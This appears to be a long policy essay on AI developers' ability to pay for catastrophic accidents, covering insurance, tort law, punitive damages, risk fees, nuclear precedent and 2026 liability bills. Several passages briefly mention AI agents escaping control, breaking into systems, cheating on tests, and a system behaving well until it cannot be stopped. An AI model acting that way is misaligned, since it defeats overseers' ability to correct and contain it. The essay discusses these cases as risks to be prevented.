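OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so its figures come from press reports. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's value slightly above Anthropic's at the offer price. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to a report by The Information relayed by cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). But it is spending faster than Anthropic, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. Unless it raises more, it could spend about half of its September funds by the end of 2027, roughly halving what victims could collect quickly.

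Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, could pay for more of a catastrophe. In mid-2025 each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions, according to Trout. Both also make large profits from advertising. If customers stopped trusting Google's AI agents, many would still use its search engine, so a disaster might destroy less of Alphabet's value than of Anthropic's. Victims would then have more to collect, but Alphabet's shareholders might also lose a smaller part of their investment if no court made the company pay.

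Smaller developers have far less to lose. Trout gives mid-2025 valuations of about $6 billion for the French company Mistral and about $1 billion for Imbue, an American startup with less than $10 million in annual revenue. Either could go bankrupt over an accident that Anthropic could pay for with a few months' revenue.

Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and run a copy. The developer cannot monitor these copies or shut them down, which leaves it little power to contain an accident after release. Victims may also find it hard to prove that the developer is liable rather than whoever ran the copy. Meta, a much larger company, has published weights too, but a small company that publishes a dangerous model has few assets to lose as well as little control over how the model is used.

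### Why insurance adds so little

Insurance could provide money that a developer doesn't have, but little of it is available. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for 3 percent of the $10 billion failure. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy of up to $50 million against errors by AI models.

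The biggest AI companies seem to want more cover than insurers will sell them. George Lewin-Smith, the head of an AI insurer called Testudo, says in the same article that they are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has insurance to sell, but Anthropic's experience supports him. Its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers notes, even though copyright lawsuits are a far more familiar risk than runaway agents. The company also warns shareholders that it may not find cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", in a passage the National Law Review quotes.

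OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. A captive can set money aside for victims' claims. But the money still comes from OpenAI, so a captive would not enable the company to pay for a larger disaster.

Insurers have good reason to be wary, because their business depends on customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If their accidents are unrelated, about 100 firms will have one, and an insurer with $130 million can almost always pay. Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of an error that costs every firm $1 million. The expected loss is still $100 million, but in one year out of a hundred, on average, the insurer owes $10 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's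 *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry can absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Insurers struggle to cover very large losses even when they understand the risk. S&P Global expects them to have trouble fully insuring data centers worth $20 billion to $30 billion at a single site, although fires and storms are familiar risks. Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover in total. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to support their home, car and other policies. Spending all of it on victims of the $5 trillion failure would cover less than a quarter of the harm.

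Insurers are also removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the organization that writes standard American policy wording issued its first exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states for general liability policies, which cover businesses that injure other people or damage their property. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

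These are numbers of permissions to exclude AI, which many insurers have not yet used. The exclusions also mainly affect businesses that use AI, rather than the companies that develop it. But if such a business can't pay its victims and its insurer won't, more victims will seek compensation from the developer. Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often promise to cover security failures that AI causes. But Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at the same time, as in the $10 billion failure of one developer's agents.

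Older exclusions may matter more in the largest disasters. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The $5 trillion failure is largely payments, power and transport failing at the same time. A business that lost weeks of income might therefore find that its insurer owed it nothing and the developer responsible was bankrupt.

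### Where each company runs out of money

The table compares the developers' resources with the two failures that have a price. It ignores competing creditors, so it is generous to victims.

| Developer | Money or assets | Value to investors | $10 billion failure | $5 trillion failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $235 billion in cash and short-term investments | $1.1 trillion | Can pay in full | Cash covers about 5% |
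| OpenAI | More than $100 billion in liquid funds | $1.25 trillion | Can pay in full | Liquid funds cover about 2% |
| Alphabet and Meta, mid-2025 | Hundreds of billions each | Low trillions each | Can pay in full | Assets cover less than 20% |
| Mistral, mid-2025 | Not public | $6 billion | At most 60% | At most 0.1% |
| Imbue, mid-2025 | Not public | $1 billion | At most 10% | At most 0.02% |

The liability at which a company becomes judgment-proof depends partly on whether its revenue continues and its investors stay confident. For Anthropic, it could be as low as $165 billion if revenue stopped for a year and suppliers collected first, or as high as $1.1 trillion if investors kept all their confidence in the company. It is probably nearer the low end, because few investors would stay confident in a company that had just caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's range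 starts lower, at $100 billion or less. Alphabet and Meta could probably pay several hundred billion dollars. Mistral would run out of money below $6 billion, and Imbue below $1 billion.

The largest developers are therefore rich enough for liability to deter a very wide range of harms. Anthropic's cash alone exceeds the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident, which was about $160 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Few industrial accidents have cost more. In the care model, a company with $1,500 billion at stake came fairly close to the best result for society as long as it always had to pay. All the large developers could pay for the $10 billion failure, so the main doubt there is whether victims would sue and prove their case.

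Trout goes further and concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem with developers' incentives. Trout finds that Alphabet and Meta could almost certainly survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, the most that insurers might cover, while many startups plausibly could not. Trout considers Anthropic and OpenAI doubtful cases, though they might be able to raise more money, and xAI somewhat safer because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. But limited liability means that Musk would not have owed xAI's debts, so victims would have depended on his willingness to pay.

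The conclusion surprised Trout, whose earlier work, like Weil's, had treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. Trout now sees more danger in the race for market share, the cost of safety research that competitors can copy, and founders' overconfidence. The paper relied on valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. Investors now value each company at more than $1 trillion, so both would easily pass the $20 billion test. A fall in AI share prices could reverse some of this increase. Trout suggests that a major AI disaster might cause such a fall, and a developer would then be unable to raise money when victims needed compensation.

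This is a good answer to what more insurance would achieve, because adding $20 billion of cover would hardly change how much a trillion-dollar company has at stake. But Trout chose $20 billion based on what insurers can provide, and the worst AI accidents could do far more harm. The $5 trillion failure would cost 250 times that amount, and every company in the table would be judgment-proof against it.

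Trout also doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. That may well be right, but if so, the wealth of the largest developers is also weaker evidence that they will be careful. Altman and Musk may care more about winning the race, or about their reputations, than about the size of a possible judgment.

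If Anthropic caused the $5 trillion failure and its suppliers also claimed their full $900 billion, victims would receive about $200 billion of the $235 billion, or 4 cents on the dollar, probably after years of litigation. Shareholders would lose more than victims received, but even a loss of $1.1 trillion would be only 22 percent of the harm.

If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the size of Anthropic's assets would make no difference. thezvi observes that the company's shares and bonds would then perform identically, although bonds normally protect investors better than shares when a company fails.

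Liability for smaller disasters could still help indirectly. Trout argues that if lesser catastrophes and extinction have related causes, preventing lesser catastrophes should also make extinction less likely. For example, a more secure test environment would keep an agent from escaping whether it was trying to cheat on a test or take over the world. The argument is weaker for an AI system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Such a system might not cause any smaller accidents first, so a company that spent money only on preventing accidents it could be sued for might never check for this behavior.

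## Laws and proposals that change how much of the loss companies face

Even the largest developers could pay for only a fraction of a $5 trillion disaster, and American law might not make them pay that fraction. Most victims of an AI accident would sue under state tort law, usually for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty to be careful, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused their harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. If they fail on any of these points, the developer owes them nothing.

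### Why a solvent developer might owe nothing

Weil notes that negligence law would require only well-established safety practices, though courts can require more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs had them. But radios were cheap and already on sale, and no court would have held the owner liable for failing to invent them. A developer that neglects research into unsolved safety problems would probably not be liable either.

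Victims must also prove that more care would have prevented their loss. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, much of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. Courts reject claims when the chain of events is too long. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model and so helps its rivals catch up. If the leading company then hurries and has an accident, the victims have no realistic claim against the developer that published the details.

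Companies do not have to pay for some of the losses they cause. Natural gas leaked from a storage field near Los Angeles for four months from October 2015, and thousands of families temporarily moved away. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover purely financial losses, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Many other states have similar rules. Much of the harm in the $5 trillion failure would be lost wages and sales while payments, power and transport were down. If 80 percent of the harm were purely financial, a company under such a rule would owe at most $1 trillion. In the care model, a company with $1.5 trillion would then spend about $3.5 billion on care instead of $4.5 billion.

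Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers adding the training and deployment of advanced AI to these activities. If courts did so, they would no longer have to decide how much testing was reasonable, and developers would benefit from discovering safety methods that courts could not yet demand.

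Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want to rely mainly on regulation, worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can directly subsidize AI research with wide public benefits instead of letting developers pass their risks on to others. Weil's reply is good, but strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has.

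### Charging companies for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to collect the money earlier, while the company can still pay. If an AI system causes a modest accident in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. In Weil's clinical-trial example, each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The punitive damages total $2 billion, the full expected loss from the catastrophe.

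That amount is enough only if a warning incident is certain to happen. Suppose a developer with $200 billion to lose runs a 0.1 percent chance of the $5 trillion failure. The expected loss is $5 billion, of which the company would pay $0.2 billion, so $4.8 billion remains unpaid. If p is the probability of the disaster and q the probability of a warning incident, the award has to be

punitive damages = p × (H − A) / q

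If the chance of a warning incident is 10 percent, the award is $48 billion, which the company can pay. If the chance is 1 percent, the award is $480 billion, more than twice what the company has. The company can pay the full award only if the chance is at least 2.4 percent, so the scheme works fully only if warning incidents are at least 24 times as likely as the disaster.

When it does work, it solves the judgment-proof problem completely, at least in theory. The company expects to lose p × A in the disaster and p × (H − A) in punitive damages, which add up to p × H, the full expected harm. In the earlier example, the company with $200 billion would spend $9 billion on care instead of $1 billion, as long as juries reduced the award to reflect the extra care.

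American courts would probably not allow awards of this size under present law. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and a developer whose agents escape by mistake may have shown neither. The Supreme Court also limits such awards on due process grounds. In 2003 it struck down an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation and indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. A $48 billion award for an incident that did $10 million of harm would be 4,800 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone harmed by a $5 trillion disaster.

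Weil accepts that these are formidable barriers but notes that some precedents support punitive damages at high multiples of compensation. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. State courts or legislatures could also drop the requirement of malice. They can't override the Constitution, but a statute that set out the formula in advance would give companies the fair warning the Court requires. Because the due-process objection is strong, Weil's scheme probably needs either such a statute or a change in the Supreme Court's position.

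Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate the risk consistently. If the chance of a warning incident were 10 percent, a jury that put the risk of the $5 trillion disaster at 0.01 percent would award $4.8 billion, and one that put it at 1 percent would award $480 billion. Developers might then see good lawyers as a better investment than safety. Weil answers that any safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can correct a bad estimate the following year, and a later correction would not help a company that a verdict had already bankrupted.

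The scheme could also discourage companies from looking for their own accidents. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it searched its own records. If searching could have cost the company $48 billion, its lawyers might have advised against it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report incidents and protecting employees who reveal them. But large awards would give victims a reason to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive ruled out a lawsuit partly because his company couldn't afford one, but many law firms would take a $48 billion case for a share of the award. Weil would put part of such awards into a fund for AI safety.

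Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if disasters come without warning, because there is no near miss to sue over. A similar problem arises if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents don't prevent large ones, because a company could then reduce its punitive damages without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either case. That seems too confident for loss of control, since a capable system with harmful aims would have a reason to avoid giving a warning.

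### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer would then start paying for the risk when it deployed a model, before any accident. A developer that couldn't get affordable insurance for a model, or persuade investors to put up the money instead, could not deploy it.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. If insurance still reduces harm overall, Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect". Insurers achieve it when they charge careful customers less, make customers bear part of each loss, inspect their work, refuse to cover reckless companies or pay for safety research. They fail when they underprice policies to win customers, or when they only advise customers to fill in forms and keep damaging information away from courts.

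In the care model, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the company's care and price it. Suppose the law required the company with $200 billion to buy cover for the whole $5 trillion. If the insurer based the premium on the care it observed, each dollar spent on care would lower the premium by the full reduction in expected harm, and the company would spend the ideal $9 billion. If the premium were the same however careful the company was, the company would have no financial reason to spend anything on care and would take less than it would without insurance. Shavell also identified this danger in his later work on compulsory cover.

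Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Bystanders, unlike customers, can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, and founders tend to underestimate rare disasters. Trout therefore opposes requiring insurance against all AI accidents. Trout prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and leads a few large developers to share one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. The shared insurer would have no competitors to undercut, and every member of a mutual would lose money if another caused a disaster. Trout would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the developer they insure, because they are unlikely to be strict with their owner.

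The difficulty with requiring insurance is that insurers can offer very little cover for losses this large. If the company with $200 billion bought $20 billion of cover, the most that Trout thinks is available, and the insurer could see how careful it was, its spending on care would rise from $1 billion to about $1.1 billion. The effect on a small developer could be much larger. Covering $20 billion against a 2 percent risk would cost at least $400 million a year, which a startup with $10 million in revenue could not afford. The requirement would therefore work as a license for small companies, with insurers deciding which of them could operate.

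### A state guarantee with a fee for risk

Since private insurers can't cover the largest disasters, Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government insure them. Any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm. In return, the state would cover the developer's liability for catastrophes. For the 0.1 percent chance of the $5 trillion failure, the fee for the part of the loss the company could not pay itself would be $4.8 billion.

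This fee has a big advantage over punitive damages because the company pays it before anything goes wrong. It doesn't require a victim to sue or a warning incident to happen first. It could even give a company a reason to prevent human extinction, although a government agency would first have to put a price on extinction.

The price depends on estimates that developers have an incentive to understate, since lower estimates save them money. Trout would collect estimates in regular surveys of independent experts and developers, and reward honest answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own opinion and predict what the others will answer. They earn a bonus if their opinion is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent think a planned model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but the group predicted on average that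 15 percent would, those 30 percent get the bonus. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the group predicts.

The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so that no company would have a reason to understate its own risk. A company could still try to raise its rivals' fees, so Trout wants independent experts to far outnumber developers.

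The survey can get experts to give honest estimates, but those estimates may still be poorly informed. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent and a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. If honest estimates for a training run ranged from 0.01 to 1 percent, the fee could range from $480 million to $48 billion.

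Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power. If the fee depended only on computing power, it would discourage large training runs, but two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee, and neither would save money by testing more. Trout does discuss setting fees company by company. The scheme needs this because, once the state covers a company's liability, the fee is the company's main financial reason to be careful.

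Trout suggests spending part of the fees on safety research, which developers underfund because their rivals can copy the results. The government would add to developers' contributions using a formula called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. A project with $100 million from one developer would get nothing extra. If four developers gave $25 million each, the project would receive $400 million, including $300 million of public money, because (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400. The formula favors research that several companies find useful, but it also rewards a company for splitting its contribution among friendly companies, so the government would have to police collusion.

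### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Friedman proposes that other AI developers pay whatever the developer responsible for a catastrophe cannot. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which a guaranty association collects money from the other insurers to pay a failed insurer's claims. Each AI developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

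Suppose five developers have $200 billion each. If one causes the $5 trillion failure, victims can now collect $1 trillion instead of $200 billion. The developer responsible still loses only its own $200 billion, so its reason to be careful has not changed. But the other four would also lose everything, so they have a strong reason to make it more careful. If the five could agree on the spending best for them as a group, they would spend about $3.5 billion on that developer's safety instead of $1 billion, and the probability of disaster would fall from 1 percent to about 0.45 percent.

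Friedman hopes for agreements of this kind, including shared safety tools and outside audits, and suggests exempting them from antitrust law so that competitors can make them. This part of the argument is plausible but unproven. Developers guard their methods from each other, and checking a rival's safety work means seeing much of what it is building. Each would also prefer that the others do the checking. Developers can struggle to monitor even their own systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agents were doing.

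A company might also take more risks if its rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman proposes that rivals pay only after the company has spent all its own assets, so that it never saves money by being careless. Friedman sees a case for making rivals pay sooner in some situations, for example if the company was close to an important safety discovery and its bankruptcy would hand its staff and technology to less careful owners. Paying sooner would save the company but weaken its reason to be careful, so Friedman suggests treating these early payments as loans that the company must repay.

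Two limits of the proposal are harder to fix. Investors might sell shares in all AI companies after a disaster, so the other developers could lose much of their value just when victims needed it. The proposal also takes effect only if a court first finds a developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely do so, developers have little reason to worry about each other's safety.

### The nuclear precedent

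American nuclear power plants have had a shared fund of this kind for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. The law limited their liability, required them to buy the private insurance available and committed the government to covering a further amount. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's part with a pool. Today an operator must carry about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, every operator pays up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. This makes about $16 billion available. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider further measures.

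The pool has never had to pay, so nobody knows how well it would work. It is large enough to cover an accident like Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, but the estimated cost of Fukushima was about ten times the size of the pool.

A cap at this level would work poorly for AI. In the care model, the company with $200 billion would spend nothing on care if the law limited its liability to $16 billion, because it would have too little to lose. Weil argues that the nuclear bargain makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent accidents. Regulators knew how to make nuclear plants safe, so they could require precautions that the capped liability did not encourage, but nobody has comparable rules for AI.

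Trout also criticizes the fees that operators paid for the government's guarantee. The government charged a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

The nuclear industry offers some support for Friedman's idea that companies can supervise each other. Later in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect and rate its members' plants. But the pool was probably not the main reason, since it could then have cost an operator only $5 million per reactor. Operators had more reason to fear that an accident at another company's plant would lead the government to close theirs.

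### Should regulation come first?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments have proper safety rules. They argue that courts develop doctrine too slowly for AI, that compensation can't deter harms too large to pay for, and that a developer who underestimates the danger may ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil responds that legislation could settle the liability rules in advance and that insurers could contribute a more cautious view of the risk. Regulators know less about AI than developers do, and rules that require known precautions give companies little reason to discover better ones.

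Weil's argument doesn't remove regulation's advantage of acting while a developer still has revenue to lose. If a regulator can block a model's release until it passes a test, the developer loses revenue immediately. This works equally well whether the possible disaster would cost $10 billion or $5 trillion. Punitive damages and risk fees also make a company pay early, but they require somebody to estimate the probability of a disaster. A regulator can require specific measures without that estimate, such as a shutdown system that works on every copy of a model, which the judgment-proof company in the earlier example had no reason to buy.

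The case for putting regulation first is stronger for the largest disasters. But regulators will miss some dangers, and a company that has satisfied its regulator should still have a reason to look for them. That reason disappears if complying with the rules also protects the company from lawsuits. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have come close to giving companies that protection.

### OpenAI's liability shield in Illinois

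Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a safety plan, follow it until the model's release and publish a report on the model. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An escaped agent that hacks other companies would fit the second of these descriptions well.

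The shield would therefore have protected developers in some disasters that they could afford. OpenAI could pay for the $10 billion failure, but it would have owed nothing if most of that counted as property damage and OpenAI had been merely careless. Because of the $1 billion threshold, a careless developer could also have owed $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage and nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. It would then have had a financial reason not to contain an accident that was about to cross the threshold.

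OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, saying that its approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (PPC Land, 2026) describes this as a change of strategy, because OpenAI had previously concentrated on opposing restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which was an exaggeration because developers would still have been liable for smaller accidents and for any they caused recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Munis that companies engaged in very dangerous activities usually cannot avoid liability just because they were not reckless.

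SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. It returned to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Anthropic had supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which would require independent audits and incident reports, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

Illinois lawmakers passed an AI audit bill in spring 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, The X Radio reports. Anthropic earns that much in less than half an hour. Lawmakers also added an amendment saying that the act gives private citizens no new way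 to sue.

### Proposals in Congress after the summer of 2026

The break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies gave senators a reason to go in the opposite direction. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September a group of them was discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty that only the commerce secretary can enforce does not by itself compensate victims, but it could help them if courts used the same standard to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

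Other proposals would change liability directly. Several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat also circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such a law would make a company more likely to have to pay, though it would not increase the amount the company could pay. This could matter a great deal for the richest developers, since in the care model even a company with $1,500 billion takes little care if it usually escapes liability. Criminal liability would also reach executives personally, and a prison sentence would hurt them however little money the company had left.

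Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating its own draft bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Like SB 3444 in Illinois, the draft has a $1 billion threshold, but it sets when the government could stop a model rather than when a developer would stop being liable. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could act only against a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

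The threshold therefore does not excuse developers from paying for accidents, whatever their size. It could still weaken prevention, because officials would need evidence of a specific and imminent danger before they could stop a model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticizes this limit and adds that developers might pay the salaries of their models' evaluators. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies".

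In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for AI legislation, including compulsory tests and a power to block models that lack adequate safeguards. He would keep existing tort law alongside the new rules. A company that followed every rule would still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. His proposal is the opposite of the Illinois shield, but it keeps the negligence rule and its problems of proof, and it does not go as far as Weil's strict liability or punitive damages.

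Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, which may improve the prospects of stricter laws, but the main proposals were still unfinished at the start of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published only an outline of their SAFE AI Act. The act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not mention lawsuits by victims.

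*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state AI laws. It also reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for AI liability rules. Businesses that use AI have reason to want such rules, because they may have to bear the losses that developers and insurers do not.

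## Shareholders who own a little of everything

The businesses that would bear those losses often have the same shareholders as the AI companies that might cause them. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run many of the largest index funds. An investor who owns shares in nearly every listed company is called a universal owner, and so bears some of the costs that one company imposes on the others.

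Spreading money this widely has two opposite effects on how much risk a shareholder wants an AI company to take. She can more easily tolerate the company's ruin because she owns plenty of other shares, but she would also lose more if its failure damaged the rest of the economy.

### Why a diversified investor can accept a company's ruin

Suppose an AI company can take a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of destroying it and otherwise raises its value by a proportion g. An investor who cared only about average returns would accept if g were above 11.1 percent. Most people also fear losing a large part of what they own. Economists often model this by assuming that halving a person's wealth hurts as much as doubling it would please. An investor with a fraction f of her wealth in the company then accepts the gamble if

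0.9 × ln(1 + f × g) + 0.1 × ln(1 − f) > 0

where ln is the natural logarithm. If she has 1 percent of her wealth in the company, she accepts any gain above 11.2 percent, so she hardly minds the risk at all. If she has 90 percent of her wealth in it, she needs a gain of about 32 percent. A gamble that offers 20 percent would appeal to the diversified investor and horrify the other one.

The same fear affects how much care an owner wants. The simple care model assumed that a company minimizes its expected costs, as diversified shareholders would want. In that model, a company with $1.5 trillion to lose in the $5 trillion failure spent about $4.5 billion on care. An owner with 90 percent of her wealth in the company would weigh its destruction about 2.6 times as heavily as a diversified shareholder would, and would want the company to spend about $7.7 billion.

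Simkovic shows how diversification and limited liability work together. Suppose a business needs $100 million of capital and has a 90 percent chance of earning $500 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $4.5 billion. On average, society gains nothing. But the owners can lose only their $100 million, so they expect to gain $440 million. Someone with her life savings in this business might still hesitate to take the risk. If she instead owned 1 percent of each of 100 such businesses, and their accidents were unrelated, she would lose money only if at least 84 failed. She could count on a gain of around $440 million, paid for by the people whom the failed businesses could not compensate.

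Managers worry more than diversified shareholders about their company failing, because they can't spread their careers over many companies. Boards try to overcome this caution by paying managers in shares. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) cites research on the 2008 financial crisis which found that the bank executives with the strongest incentives to raise the share price worked at the banks that took the greatest risks and lost the most. This is only a correlation, and bolder banks may have preferred that kind of pay. But it fits the theory that paying managers in shares makes them take more risks, and AI companies also pay their staff largely in shares.

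### When the disaster damages the rest of the portfolio

Simkovic's investor can ignore accidents because they are unrelated to one another and because she owns none of the things they destroy. Neither condition would hold in an economy-wide AI disaster. *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, a 1996 article by Hansen and Lott, makes the general point that if companies harm one another, diversified shareholders want each company to maximize the value of their whole portfolio rather than its own value, and so to count harm to the other companies they own as a cost.

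Armour and Gordon applied this reasoning to banks. Diversified shareholders ordinarily want a company to take more risk than a sole owner would, but they want a bank to take less if its collapse would bring down other companies. The bank's share price doesn't reflect the losses at those companies, so a manager who maximizes it can make the bank's own shareholders poorer.

The care model can illustrate how much this could matter for AI. Suppose the $5 trillion failure destroys the AI company's $1.5 trillion value, costs other listed companies $3 trillion and costs everyone else $0.5 trillion. A universal owner counts the first two amounts, or $4.5 trillion. In billions of dollars, her best level of care, x, satisfies (1 + x)² = 0.02 × 4,500 = 90, so x is about 8.5.

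| Owner of the AI company | Care wanted, in billions | Probability of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Investor with 90 percent of her wealth in it | $7.7 | 0.23% |
| Investor with a small stake and no shares in the companies harmed | $4.5 | 0.37% |
| Universal owner | $8.5 | 0.21% |
| Society's best choice | $9 | 0.2% |

A universal owner would therefore want almost as much care as society does. The amount she wants also depends much less on the AI company's wealth. If the company were worth only $200 billion, it would spend $1 billion on care if left to itself, but she would want it to spend $7 billion, because most of her loss would be in other companies.

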